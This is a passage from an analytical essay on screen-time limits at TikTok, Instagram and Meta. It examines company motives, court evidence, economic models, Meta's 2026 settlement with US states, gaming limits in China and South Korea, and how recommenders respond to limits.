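| Reputation | Easy to describe in a headline | On if that impresses parents and reporters | Press coverage and surveys of trust |
| Legal safety | Matches what laws and courts ask for | On once regulators or courts expect it | Compliance, and a record to show a jury |
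| Real concern | As strong as it needs to be to help | On for people it is likely to help, even if use falls | Less unwanted use, better sleep, users who are glad of it later |

A company might offer a reminder that people can dismiss with a tap because it wants to keep its users, or because it sincerely thinks people should decide for themselves. What the company does after testing a limit is better evidence of its motive. If the test shows that the limit does almost nothing, a company that mainly wants to help people will try to strengthen it, while one that mainly wants good publicity can leave it alone for as long as outsiders don't know the result.

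### How TikTok defined success

The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2024) quotes TikTok's plans for its default 60-minute limit. Staff chose 60 minutes because much of the recent research recommended an hour or less for adolescents, and they noted that roughly 40 per cent of teenagers spent more than two hours a day on the app. But the plan listed three measures of success and, according to Kentucky, reducing teenagers' time on the app was not one of them. The complaint names only the first measure, "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage".

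Under the plan, TikTok would accept a fall of up to 10 per cent in teenagers' daily time, but would revisit the limit's design if the fall was larger. Teenagers averaged 108.5 minutes a day in the company's test, so the largest acceptable fall was about 11 minutes. If every teenager had stopped at the 60-minute limit, the average would have fallen by at least 48.5 minutes, or 45 per cent, which is more than four times the fall TikTok would accept.

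The ceiling alone doesn't prove bad faith. A sudden drop in use might have meant that the prompt was driving teenagers to another app, which would be a good reason to reconsider the design. TikTok was also prepared to lose about seven times as much teenage viewing as it did. The stronger evidence against the view that TikTok acted out of concern for users is that the plan, as Kentucky describes it, set no minimum effect. When the test showed a fall of only a minute and a half, the company did not redesign the tool.

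TikTok applied a stricter condition to other screen-time features, including a dashboard. Zhu Wenjia, its global head of research and development, would accept a 5 per cent drop in time spent among groups such as minors and excessive users, but no drop in retention, the share of users who keep coming back. Staff expected no significant drop in use because the feature was "only improving awareness and is not an intervention". Among minors, use did not appear to change, as staff had expected.

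An employee wrote in a chat message that the goal of these features was "not to reduce the time spent" but to improve users' experience and satisfaction, and ultimately to "contribute to DAU [daily active users] and retention". This closely matches the retention explanation. An internal report found that the biggest thing putting users off TikTok was their belief that it was addictive, so a tool that makes people feel in control could remove that worry without reducing their use.

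News reports have sometimes merged these documents. *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) presents the public-trust measure and the remark about not reducing time as one manager's statement about the 60-minute limit. The complaint takes them from separate documents. Both support the same conclusion, but they show two motives for two sets of tools.

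Staff further down the company showed signs of real concern. The report on addictiveness also concluded that compulsive use was "rampant" and that users needed better tools to manage it. In another document, staff criticised TikTok for hiding its screen-time settings behind several screens. They wrote that the company should make the settings easier to find if this was an important problem to solve.

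TikTok has replied that Kentucky quotes its documents misleadingly and out of context. It said it stood by the safeguards it had "voluntarily launched", including default screen-time limits and parental controls (Valinsky, in *Sealed TikTok court documents show time limit tool effectively did nothing*). When Hawaii filed a similar lawsuit, the company said it had spent billions of dollars on trust and safety and introduced more than 50 preset protections for teenagers, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Accused by State of Hawaii of Purposely Addicting Kids*.

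The context could matter, because the two success measures that Kentucky doesn't name might, for example, have concerned how teenagers felt about the limit. But the fact that TikTok acted voluntarily doesn't help to identify its motive, because all four explanations give a company a reason to act before anyone forces it to. TikTok introduced the limit in March 2023, the month its chief executive, Shou Chew, testified before Congress. It then advertised in the *Washington Examiner*, which adults are more likely than teenagers to read, that teen accounts "automatically" had a 60-minute limit.

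A Kentucky court refused to dismiss the case in February 2026 (State AG Report's *TikTok Can’t Scroll Past Kentucky’s Lawsuit*). That ruling does not establish that Kentucky has read the documents correctly.

### Why Take a Break stayed opt-in

The evidence about Instagram comes mainly from George Volichenko, the data scientist who measured how few teenagers used Take a Break. His team wanted the reminder on by default but thought it unrealistic to ask for this for all teenagers, so they proposed it only for 13-year-olds who were just joining. Leadership still refused. According to MLex, he told the jury that there was great fear of "large declines" in Instagram's audience figures, which several levels of management would have had to explain to their superiors.

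Leaders refused even the narrower proposal, although new 13-year-olds can account for only a small part of Instagram's use at any one time. They may have feared setting a precedent. They may also have thought that what people do in their first weeks shapes how much they use an app for years. TikTok's documents describe a "habit moment" that a new user reaches after watching 260 videos in the first week.

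When Volichenko raised the low adoption figures, his manager reassured him that part of the team's purpose was to protect Meta from lawsuits it expected. Ortutay reports the word as "primarily", but MLex and the Daily Journal's *Ex-Meta scientist says wellbeing team partly aimed to shield company from lawsuits* (2026) both quote Volichenko as saying "partially", which is probably right. His manager also told him to announce the findings as improvements to the tool, according to a Courthouse News report cited by The Next Web.

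This is one former employee's memory of a conversation, and he left because he disagreed with the company's values. A manager might say such a thing to console a disappointed colleague. But Volichenko was testifying under subpoena and without pay, and he did not take every chance to hurt Meta. When its lawyer, Brian Stekloff, asked whether the company's communication about the tool had been a sham, he answered, "No, it was accurate." He said the team had reached its goal, though he did not think it was ambitious enough.

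His answer makes deliberate deception less likely, but it isn't evidence of concern for users. A company can truthfully report that it met a target it had set low enough to protect its audience figures.

Jurors also saw an internal document about how Meta responds to regulation, which stated that the company sometimes accepts a fine and sometimes complies "in the most minimal or literal way possible". The states' lawyers questioned Francesco Fogu, a product design director, about the document, and he said he did not remember whether he had written those words. The passage supports the legal explanation as an account of how Meta generally behaves, but it isn't about Take a Break.

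Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, denied that Meta had stalled on the tool. He testified that Instagram had sent teenagers notifications encouraging them to turn the reminder on, and made it a default after the notifications helped less than the company had hoped (Gizmodo's *At Trial, Instagram Head Denies Having ‘Stalled’ Teen ‘Take a Break’ Feature*). We would expect a company that wanted the tool to work to keep trying to raise adoption. But Instagram didn't make the reminder a default until almost three years after its launch and eleven months after more than 40 states had sued Meta, so legal pressure explains the timing at least as well.

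Reputation mattered too. When *The Wall Street Journal* published critical articles about Facebook's research on its users' well-being, the company replied with a list of nearly ten tools it had introduced since 2018, including a time dashboard and a mode that mutes notifications (Meta's *The WSJ Report Ignores Our Approach to Well-Being Research* (2021)). The tools were useful in answering the press, but this doesn't show that Meta built them for that purpose, since a company would also cite tools it had built for good reasons.

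Individual incentives may explain how a company with many well-meaning employees ends up with weak tools. Arturo Bejar, the former engineering director, testified that performance reviews and pay for people working on user-facing products depended mostly on how many users there were and how long they stayed (Ortutay (2026), in *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*). A manager who approved a default that cut teenagers' use by 5 per cent would have had to answer for the loss, even if everyone involved thought the change was good for them.

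### Can less use now mean more use later?

The retention explanation needs evidence that a company can gain by holding back. The best evidence is an experiment with notifications that Facebook's data scientists described in a 2022 post, "Notifications: why less is more". A blog post, *Analytics at Meta* (2023), reproduces the main passage of the 2022 post.

Facebook sent some users only the few notifications it predicted they would rate most highly in a survey. At first, these users used the app less. The data scientists suspected that more satisfied users would eventually come back more often, so they let the experiment run for a year. Use gradually recovered, and by the end of the year these users were on Facebook more than they would have been with the usual notifications. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of how technology companies run experiments, confirms that they were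 compared with a control group. Neither account gives the size of the gain.

Evidence from elsewhere is similar. In 2012 YouTube began ranking videos by watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell in the short term but retention rose in the long term, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024). In another experiment on real users, software that took account of the long-term effects of push notifications sent fewer of them. People opened a larger share, and in the most successful version the number of daily users also rose (*Should I send this notification?* (2022)). Picking out the most successful version tends to exaggerate an effect, so this is weaker support than Facebook's result.

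These delays help to explain why a company might reject a limit that would have paid off. *Evaluating for the long term* reports that when a social media company changes its ranking, the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the rest of the effect builds up at the same rate, the share visible after t months is

1 − 0.5ᵗ

A manager looking at the results of a two-week test would therefore see only about 29 per cent of the eventual gain in daily users, but nearly all of the loss in minutes, because that loss appears on the first day, when limits start interrupting people.

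Time limits are very different from notifications. Facebook removed interruptions that people didn't much want, without interfering with their sessions, whereas a daily limit cuts short a session that someone is enjoying. Muting tools such as Quiet Mode are the most similar to Facebook's change. For reminders and daily limits, the main evidence is the finding that less sceptical users opened TikTok more often when it offered to help them stop, and that study also has weaknesses.

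Facebook's result also counts against the hope that commercial interest will lead companies to help people cut down. The experiment succeeded because people ended up using Facebook more. People annoyed by pointless alerts were probably better off, as was Facebook, but those who wanted to spend less time there got a more pleasant app that took up more of their day.

### Selling to people who misjudge themselves

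In 2004, Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier modelled a profit-seeking firm whose customers have a self-control problem called present bias and only partly realise it. In their model, the firm designs its contracts around the gap between what customers expect to do and what they will do. A gym charges a flat fee and little or nothing per visit because members overestimate how often they will come. Customers underestimate their future use of goods that are pleasant now and costly later, such as credit card borrowing, so the firm prices each unit above cost.

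Using a feed is pleasant at the time but has drawbacks later. The feed is free, but the company earns advertising revenue from every extra minute, including minutes that users didn't expect to spend. Unlike a gym with a flat fee, which makes more money from members who stay at home, an app funded by advertising makes nothing from people who stay away. According to one TikTok document, this business model "encourages optimization for time spent in the app".

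In a 2010 model of lending, Paul Heidhues and Botond Kőszegi showed how a firm can profit when its customers don't follow through on their plans. The lender offers cheap credit to borrowers who repay quickly and charges a large penalty for delay. Borrowers who overestimate their self-control find the offer attractive because they expect to repay on time, but they then delay and pay the penalty.

A soft limit could work in a similar way, with extra viewing in place of the penalty. Anna expected a mildly annoying reminder to stop her on Tuesday night, but she tapped through it because the pull of the feed was stronger than she had predicted. Suppose that on Monday she had been thinking of deleting TikTok. She keeps the app because she expects the reminder to work, so TikTok keeps both the user and the late-night hour. With a lockout she would also have stayed, but TikTok would have lost the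 hour. TikTok would only have to choose between offering her a lockout and losing her if she knew how strong the pull would be and therefore saw that the reminder was useless.

This analogy is an inference from the lending model, which is not about apps. A firm that tests many designs and keeps those that retain the most users and minutes of use would tend to arrive at soft limits, even if no one there intended that result or understood why they work.

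In the model Shota Ichihashi and Byung-Cheol Kim present in *Addictive Platforms* (2023), making a service more addictive lowers the benefit of joining but makes each further minute harder to resist. The platform therefore has to weigh how many people join against how long they stay. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) describes a related trade-off in which very addictive content lengthens sessions but drives users away, so they start fewer new ones.

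This trade-off gives a simple test of the retention explanation. Total use is the number of users times the average minutes each one spends. If a limit cuts everyone's time by 1.4 per cent, as TikTok's did for teenagers, it has to prevent about 1.4 in every 100 users from leaving to keep total use from falling. If it cuts time by 16 per cent, as the harder limits in *Digital Addiction* did, it has to prevent 16 in every 100 from leaving. Some people do quit because they feel addicted, but it is hard to believe that 16 in every 100 would.

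### The company's calculation

All four motives can go into one inequality. If the company cares only about money, it gains from offering a limit when

N × m × r < R + T + L

On the left side, N is the number of people who use the limit, m is the number of minutes it cuts from each person's daily use, and r is the company's revenue per minute. The right side contains the daily values of better retention (R), more public trust (T) and greater legal safety (L). A company that also cares about its users would add their benefit to the right side.

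A hypothetical platform has 100 million teenage users and earns half a cent per minute of use. Its soft limit reduces use by 1.5 minutes a day for each person who has it, and its hard limit by 22 minutes, roughly the reductions in TikTok's test and in *Digital Addiction*.

| Limit | Users who have it | Minutes each loses a day | Revenue lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, opt-in | 1 million | 1.5 | $2.7 million |
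| Hard, opt-in | 1 million | 22 | $40 million |
| Soft, default | 90 million | 1.5 | $246 million |
| Hard, default | 90 million | 22 | $3.6 billion |

If each limit were worth $100 million a year to the company in retention, trust and legal safety, the company would make money from either opt-in limit and lose money on either default. The soft opt-in limit would be the most profitable, with a net gain of about $97 million a year, compared with $60 million for the hard one.

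The assumption that all four bring the same gains is roughly right as long as outsiders can't see how well a limit works. A company can announce a reminder in the same words whether one teenager in 500 uses it or half of them do. Low adoption therefore reduces the usage the company loses without reducing the trust it gains. TikTok's staff, for example, expected a setting for muting notifications to have no effect on time spent or daily users because few people would adopt it.

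A default becomes worth more to a company once reporters, regulators and courts start asking how many teenagers use a tool. In the example, switching the soft limit on for everyone costs about $243 million a year more than leaving it opt-in, and making that default hard costs a further $3.4 billion. A company under growing pressure would therefore move to a soft default long before it considered a hard one. Instagram's decision in 2024 fits this pattern, and so do TikTok's ceilings of 5 and 10 per cent, because they cap N × m directly as a share of total viewing time.

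The example leaves out any concern for users, which would change the result if it were strong enough. If all 22 minutes were unwanted and the company valued preventing each one at more than half a cent, even the hard default would be worth offering. Instagram's leaders at the time refused to switch on a dismissible reminder for new 13-year-olds, which suggests that they either put a much lower value on preventing such minutes or doubted that the reminder would prevent many.

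A limit offered for legal protection can also create legal risk. The judge in the Oakland trial, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, explained that the case was about whether Meta had misrepresented its products, and The Next Web reports that there would have been no case if Meta had said nothing. The Kentucky Attorney General accuses TikTok of advertising a 60-minute limit without telling parents that teenagers could get past it. Publicising a weak limit can therefore win a company trust at first but help to bring a lawsuit later. The company can reduce that risk by strengthening the limit or by describing it more modestly, but only strengthening it reduces viewing time.

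## What happens when strict limits are imposed?

Teenagers in most American states will soon have time limits on Instagram and Facebook that they cannot switch off themselves. Meta agreed to the limits in August 2026, but most of the deadlines fall after early December, so it is too soon to know what effect the limits will have. The best evidence on strict limits comes from video games in China, where a tougher rule did not detectably reduce heavy play. Even a limit that works would be weak evidence of what teenagers want, because other people chose it for them.

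### What Meta agreed to

The settlement ended the federal trial in Oakland at which Volichenko and Mosseri had testified. Meta reached it with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Calvert (2026) confirms in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General Over Alleged Harms to Minors* that the judge approved it. According to PPC Land (2026), she signed the order on 26 August, the day the parties filed it, and the agreement took effect the next day. The terms below come mainly from PPC Land's account of the agreement's text.

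| Measure | Default for under-18s | What stays available |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Instagram and Facebook combined | Messages, settings and videos of at least 22 minutes |
| Night block | Midnight to 6am | Messages and settings |
| Muted notifications | 10pm to 7am, and 8am to 3pm on school days | Security alerts, and messages during school hours |
| Pauses and notices | A pause after 60 and 90 minutes in a day, and a notice after every 15 minutes of continuous use | Everything, once the pause is over |

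Suppose Leo, the fifteen-year-old who could tap past TikTok's limit, starts scrolling Instagram at 9pm. The app pauses at 10pm and again at 10:30, and the feed closes at 11pm. His allowance resets at midnight, but the night block starts then too, so he can't scroll again until 6am. He can message his friends all night, and until midnight he can watch a 25-minute video. Meta is not allowed to suggest either, or to suggest Facebook instead. A second account would share the same two hours, and Meta must use device identifiers, phone numbers and email addresses to look for accounts he hasn't declared.

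Only a parent can loosen the limit, and the parent and Leo have to link their accounts first. Before loosening it, Meta must ask the parent whether the change is for that day, a week, 30 days or until further notice. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, points out that linking shows the parent the usernames of Leo's connections and of the people who message him.

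The limit works only if Meta knows that Leo is under 18. Under the agreement, age checks bought from other companies may misclassify up to 3 per cent of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10 per cent of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults. For methods that Meta builds itself, the maximums in the first year are 7 and 14 per cent, so Meta could meet its targets that year while about one in seven 16- and 17-year-olds had no limit.

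Meta must introduce the pauses by late December 2026. PPC Land gives a general six-month deadline of late February 2027 for the product changes, and Meta has a year to introduce the age checks. The daily limit and night block then last for five years, unless Meta's rivals accept similar rules.

An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance and receive data on how well the pauses work among teenagers who average more than 60 or 90 minutes a day. This is close to what Fairplay wanted regulators to ask for. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that studies platforms, told Bansal and Hendrix (*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026) that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents may therefore never see the figures that regulators use to judge whether the pauses work.

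Meta will pay these states about $11.7 billion in ten instalments, plus roughly half a billion for legal costs and older privacy claims. Another $5 billion depends on what its rivals do. Meta (2026) gives a higher total of about $18 billion, but its list of signatories includes Texas. Keller (2026) reports in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* that Texas settled separately for $1 billion, which probably explains most of the difference.

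### The one-hour clause

If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent duties, Meta's daily limit would fall to one hour per app, its night block would run from 10pm to 7am, and both would last for the full ten years of the agreement. The combined limit for Instagram and Facebook would stay at two hours, so the effect on teenagers would depend on how they divide their time between the two apps. Leo, who uses only Instagram, would lose up to an hour a day, while a friend who spends an hour on each app would lose nothing during the day.

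The rivals can trigger the clause by signing a binding commitment, by coming under a law with similar requirements, or by adopting the measures voluntarily and having an auditor certify them. They also need age checks at least as strict as Meta's. A new app would have to join them if it had 5 million American teenage users a month and they used it for an average of 30 minutes a day over four months. Messaging apps, video games and AI chatbots don't count, although teenagers could also move to those.

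Meta supports the clause by arguing that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another". If so, a limit on one company's apps would reduce that company's audience without freeing much of teenagers' evenings.

Platformer calls the arrangement a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated. In an invented example with two similar apps, a strict limit costs a company $30 million a year in lost viewing and brings it $35 million in public trust and legal safety. If only one company has a limit, it loses another $20 million because some teenagers follow their friends to the other app, and the other company gains $30 million from the extra viewing.

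| | B has a strict limit | B has no limit |
|---|---|---|
| A has a strict limit | A: +$5m, B: +$5m | A: −$15m, B: +$30m |
| A has no limit | A: +$30m, B: −$15m | A: $0, B: $0 |

A earns more without a limit, whatever B does. If B has a limit, A makes $30 million without one instead of $5 million with one, and if B has no limit, A breaks even instead of losing $15 million. B faces the same choice, so neither company sets a limit, although each would be $5 million better off if both did.

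The result depends on how many teenagers switch. If switching cost A less than $5 million, A would profit from a limit even while B had none, and Meta would have a much weaker excuse for waiting. Switching seems to be common, but it doesn't replace all the lost time. In *Digital Addiction*, adults who cut 22 minutes a day from six apps spent 12 more minutes a day on other apps. That experiment covered several rival apps at once, so a limit on Meta's apps alone might lead to more switching. Teenagers might switch more than adults, or they might switch less because their friends will face the same limit.

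Now that Meta must have a limit, its rivals face B's choice between the left-hand and right-hand cells of the top row. B makes $5 million if it joins and $30 million if it stays out, so only a threat worth more than $25 million a year would persuade it to join. The threat would have to be larger still if joining meant paying a settlement. The states can make such a threat by suing, and the extra $5 billion gives them a reason to. For the states to receive that money, any of the three rivals with annual profits above $10 billion must also owe them at least as much as Meta's extra payments. Keller calls this a "bounty" on competitors and has found no precedent for it.

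Meta does reasonably well whether or not its rivals join. If they do, it pays more, but they face the same restrictions. If they don't, it keeps the $5 billion and its own limits expire sooner.

### How the rivals have responded

TikTok settled with Alabama a month later. Keller found that the terms look similar to Meta's, sometimes word for word, but that TikTok's product commitments are "pretty weak" by comparison. Like Meta, TikTok pays the state more if others follow, with $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with it.

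The one-hour clause is meant to bring the industry up to Meta's standard, but a weak settlement with TikTok could undermine it in two ways. First, the states might not be able to count the settlement as equivalent, and Meta's limit would then stay at two hours. Second, Bansal and Hendrix describe a separate clause that lets Meta get the same treatment if a competitor settles comparable claims on more favourable terms. Alabama signed agreements with both companies, so if TikTok's terms there qualify as more favourable, Meta could ask the state to loosen its own.

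The tighter phase of the Alabama agreement depends on YouTube and Snap, but the agreement doesn't bind either of them. NPR's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point' for reining in Big Tech* (2026) reports that YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat had all settled earlier lawsuits similar to those against Meta, and that thousands more were pending. Calvert thinks Google, which owns YouTube, must either pay about $5.3 billion and change its design now or fight the states later. A trial would also cost money, but Google could win it, so the choice isn't obvious.

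### What stays the same

Meta must let teenagers choose a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow, but Amnesty International (2026) objects that the personalised feed remains the default. The 5Rights Foundation's *Meta settles in landmark child safety trial but stops short of meaningful default improvements* similarly criticises the whole agreement for relying on access restrictions and optional features while leaving the engagement-driven design in place.

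Adults get much less than teenagers. Ortutay and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*, report that people over 18 can adopt versions of some controls, such as daily time-limit reminders, but can't opt into the overall teenage settings. Anna, who wanted a lockout, can't choose the settings that a seventeen-year-old gets by default, even though Meta will have built them and will be running them on the same app.

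### Objections and replies

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, calls the settlement a "significant milestone" but compares it to rationing alcohol or cigarettes to two hours a day. He thinks the app will be as harmful as before during those two hours, and that its recommendations will leave teenagers craving more when the feed closes. The comparison slightly understates the limit's benefit, since someone who smokes for two hours a day instead of four takes in less smoke. But he is right that a company can comply with every time limit without improving the time people still spend on its app. He wants Meta to be required to achieve results, with someone independent measuring the harm.

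Supporters reply that the agreement was a compromise but still achieved a lot. In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids or a Digital Rights Risk?* (Jackson, 2026), Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, says it was "not perfect" but included many protections her group had been fighting for, including meaningful time limits. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay expects the auditor to make sure the protections work. That answers part of Béjar's objection, but the auditor's recommendations are not binding, and Meta can satisfy the rule on pauses by documenting why it left them unchanged.

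EFF thinks time limits, blackout hours and scheduled pauses are useful and that people of all ages should have them, but it objects to limits that users don't set for themselves. Teenagers also use social media for research and activism, and some have jobs that leave them free only at night. The exemptions for messages and long videos help a little, and a parent can grant more time. Neither helps a teenager who has no parent they can safely ask, or who would have to reveal their contacts to get an extra half-hour.

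EFF's other main worry is the age checks, which apply to adults as well. It argues that adults who refuse the check will get the teenage restrictions, but the clause it quotes makes an exception for unchecked new users who give an adult age. PPC Land reads this as leaving those users with only two protections, one on contact from suspicious adults and one on recommended content. However, adults whom Meta later suspects of being teenagers get the full restrictions if they refuse another check.

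Free-speech lawyers have a different complaint. In *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, Kosseff (2026) calls the settlement "jawboning", which means a government pressuring a company into restricting speech that the government couldn't restrict directly. His clearest example is that Meta must hide like counts from teenagers by default, although a federal appeals court had blocked a similar rule in a California law in 2025. He expects defenders to reply that Meta agreed voluntarily. He answers that Meta had warned of liability of up to $1.4 trillion, and that the company can't give up its users' rights on their behalf.

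This argument is stronger for the rules about content and like counts than for the time limit, which doesn't single out any subject. But a time limit still cuts people off from lawful speech, and states that impose one by law have to defend it. Virginia passed a law in 2025 that limits under-16s to one hour a day on each platform by default, and NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued on free-speech grounds. A company that has signed a settlement won't bring that kind of challenge. Keller adds that a settlement gives the people affected, including children, no real chance to object.

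### Europe's objection to time-management tools

European regulators have focused on app design. In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the European Union's Digital Services Act, published preliminary findings that TikTok's addictive design broke that law, citing its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system. The Commission considered TikTok's time-management tools ineffective because they were easy to dismiss and added little friction, and it said parental controls required time and skill from parents. TikTok's own test, in which use fell by 1.4 per cent, supports the criticism of the time-management tools.

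The Commission suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them. PPC Land reports that in July the Commission reached preliminary findings about addictive design at Meta, again naming infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. Preliminary findings are accusations that a company can answer before the Commission decides. If the final decision goes against the company, the Commission can fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

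The American settlement meets the Commission's objection about friction, because Leo can't dismiss the two-hour limit. It does little about the Commission's other objection, because infinite scroll remains, teenagers have to turn autoplay off themselves, and the recommender can work as it did before until they reach the limit.

### What happened when governments limited gaming

China has gone much further than the American states. In November 2019 it limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays, with none between 10pm and 8am. In 2021 it cut this to one hour, from 8pm to 9pm, and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

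In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (2023), David Zendle and co-authors tested whether the 2019 rule had reduced the share of accounts with very long playing times. They analysed more than 7 billion hours of play in China before and after the rule took effect, using records supplied by a games-technology company. An account was 1.14 times as likely to be played heavily in any given week after the rule as before it. The researchers had decided in advance to treat only a doubling or halving as meaningful, so they concluded that there was no real change. An analysis of the 2021 rule gave a similar result.

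The study's records didn't show players' ages, which is a large gap. Most accounts may have belonged to adults, whom the rule didn't affect. Suppose minors held a fifth of the heavily used accounts and the rule stopped half of them from playing heavily. Heavy play would then fall by only 10 per cent overall, and a modest rise among adults could hide it. The study therefore gives good evidence that the rule didn't greatly change gaming as a whole, but much weaker evidence about how it affected a typical minor.

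Minors could also have played on an adult's account, and the data can't distinguish them from adults playing for themselves. American teenagers could get around limits the same way. Meta has to search for hidden accounts and recheck adults who behave like teenagers, which may make this harder, but a teenager who borrows a parent's phone would be difficult to detect.

South Korea tried a night block with the same hours as Meta's. In 2011 it barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6am, and it abolished the rule a decade later. Jiyun Choi and co-authors (2018) compared adolescents covered by the rule with older ones who weren't, and found no meaningful lasting change in the covered group's internet use or sleep. The rule applied only to games, so a teenager could close a game at midnight and open a video, which is the problem Meta describes.

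The studies suggest measuring teenagers' sleep and total screen time, because they could spend an hour less on Instagram without any change in either. Neither country's experience shows that Meta's limit will fail, since Meta runs both apps, can count minutes across them and will have an auditor checking its work.

### Why an imposed limit says little about preferences

Meta's settlement shows that a large platform can add up a teenager's time across two apps and several accounts, close the feed while leaving messages working, and accept an obligation to do so for years. Companies will find it harder to argue that such limits are impractical.

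An imposed limit doesn't show that teenagers want one. If Leo stops at two hours, we learn only that the feed closed. If he never asks for more time, he may be content, or he may not want his father to see who messages him. He may also never reach the limit. Only about 40 per cent of teenagers on TikTok spent more than two hours a day there, so if Meta's teenage users are similar, most of them will rarely reach it. An imposed limit could also suit teenagers who would never set one themselves, since some people want to use an app less only if their friends do too.

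The settlement could eventually provide better evidence, because its limits end when users turn 18. If many people then set a two-hour limit for themselves, they probably valued the old one. This test will understate demand for limits, though, because Meta offers adults weaker tools.

The other is the chronological feed, which teenagers can choose without a parent. Meta must offer it within ten days of identifying a new teenage account and again every 90 days, unless the teenager turns the reminders off, and it may not preselect or favour either answer. Unlike most adoption rates, the share of teenagers who choose this feed would come from answers to a direct question. They would still be choosing between only two feeds, and the chronological one may not be the best alternative to the one Meta ranks, but their answers would be about the feed itself rather than the time they spend on it.

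## Does a limit change what the feed recommends?

A usage limit does not by itself change what a feed recommends, because it ends the session without changing how the software ranks posts. A company could use people's limits to pick content they would be happier with later, but there is no known public evidence that any large platform does this. In the closest experiment, a recommender apparently learned from a campaign telling people to go to sleep, and they used the app more at night.

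### Capping a feed and changing its objective

Suppose Anna limits TikTok to 30 minutes a day. The videos she sees in that time depend on the recommender's objective, which is the quantity the software is built to maximise, such as predicted watch time. TikTok could change that objective with or without the limit, for example by ranking videos by how likely Anna is to say later that they were worth watching.

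*SwitchTube* (2026), which presents a prototype tool for YouTube users, notes that screen-time tools mostly restrict how much people watch. Users care about that amount, but they also worry about the quality of what they watch, such as the balance between entertainment and educational videos.

In February 2026, European regulators called on TikTok to introduce effective breaks and, separately, to adapt its recommender. In November they issued preliminary findings about the For You feed. Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, reports that they want TikTok to stop relying on viewing time when it recommends videos and to give more weight to users' explicit preferences. That would change the recommender's objective even for users with no usage limit. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that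 officials described the case as the first in which EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see.

The EU's guidelines on protecting minors set a much narrower test for interruptions to scrolling. *Can't Stop* (2026) points out that the guidelines count an interruption as effective if it deters minors from spending more time on the platform. By that standard, a limit that cuts off the videos Anna's sister sends her succeeds as much as one that cuts off strangers' arguments.

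### Do platforms learn from people's limits?

A feed that learned from Anna's limit would show her fewer of the videos that keep her watching past it. X's published list of the actions its recommender predicts doesn't include usage limits, but most of X's rivals publish much less about their ranking, so one of them could be using limits without disclosing it.

There is weak evidence that TikTok does not use people's limits to change what it recommends. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) accuses the company of disregarding signs of compulsive use when it assessed risks, such as how long minors watch at night and how often people open the app. The accusation is not about TikTok's ranking formula, but a company that ignored these signs when assessing risks would be unlikely to use them to rank videos.

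The closest evidence comes from an experiment that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran in spring 2022, which Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analyse in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos urging viewers to go to bed. Between 1am and 5am, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores for a randomly chosen tenth of its users, until each user had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

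During the campaign, the first group used the app 14.75 per cent more between 1am and 5am than the second group, and 2.18 per cent more overall. Eight weeks later, their night-time use was still 3.6 per cent higher. Over those eight weeks, games also made up about 4 per cent more of their recommendations than of the second group's, and books about 2 per cent less.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The bedtime videos supplied the missing data, and the software then chose more engaging videos. On this account, it used people's reactions to a sleep message as evidence of their taste in entertainment, as one would expect from a system built to predict engagement.

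The small change in recommendations is a reason for caution. The campaign showed a reminder to only about 16 in 100 users who would not otherwise have seen one, so those users' night-time use must have risen by about 93 per cent on average. Yet celebrity entertainment rose only from 2.03 per cent of recommendations to about 2.06 per cent. Better choices within each category may explain more of the rise, but the researchers infer this from viewing patterns and did not observe the software updating. They also did not measure whether users were glad of the change. The platform chose to show these reminders, so the experiment does not show how a recommender would respond to limits that users set.

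### How pull and value produce a session

Kleinberg and colleagues built a model to explain why a recommender can easily learn the wrong thing. In the model, each user has an impulsive system, which responds only to the latest item, and a deliberate one, which plans ahead. They treat the deliberate system's preferences as what the user actually wants. This assumption is disputed, but it lets them calculate whether a session was worthwhile.

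Four quantities describe Anna's session.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | Average value of a video to her deliberate system while it is still interested |
| W | Value of what she would otherwise do in that time |
| q | Probability, after each video, that her deliberate system still wants more |
| p | Pull: the probability that a video hooks her impulsive system |

If a video hooks Anna, she watches the next one automatically, whether or not she would choose to on reflection. Otherwise, she uses her deliberate system to decide, continuing if she is still interested and leaving if she has had enough. She also uses it to decide whether to open the app, knowing that she may stay longer than she wants.

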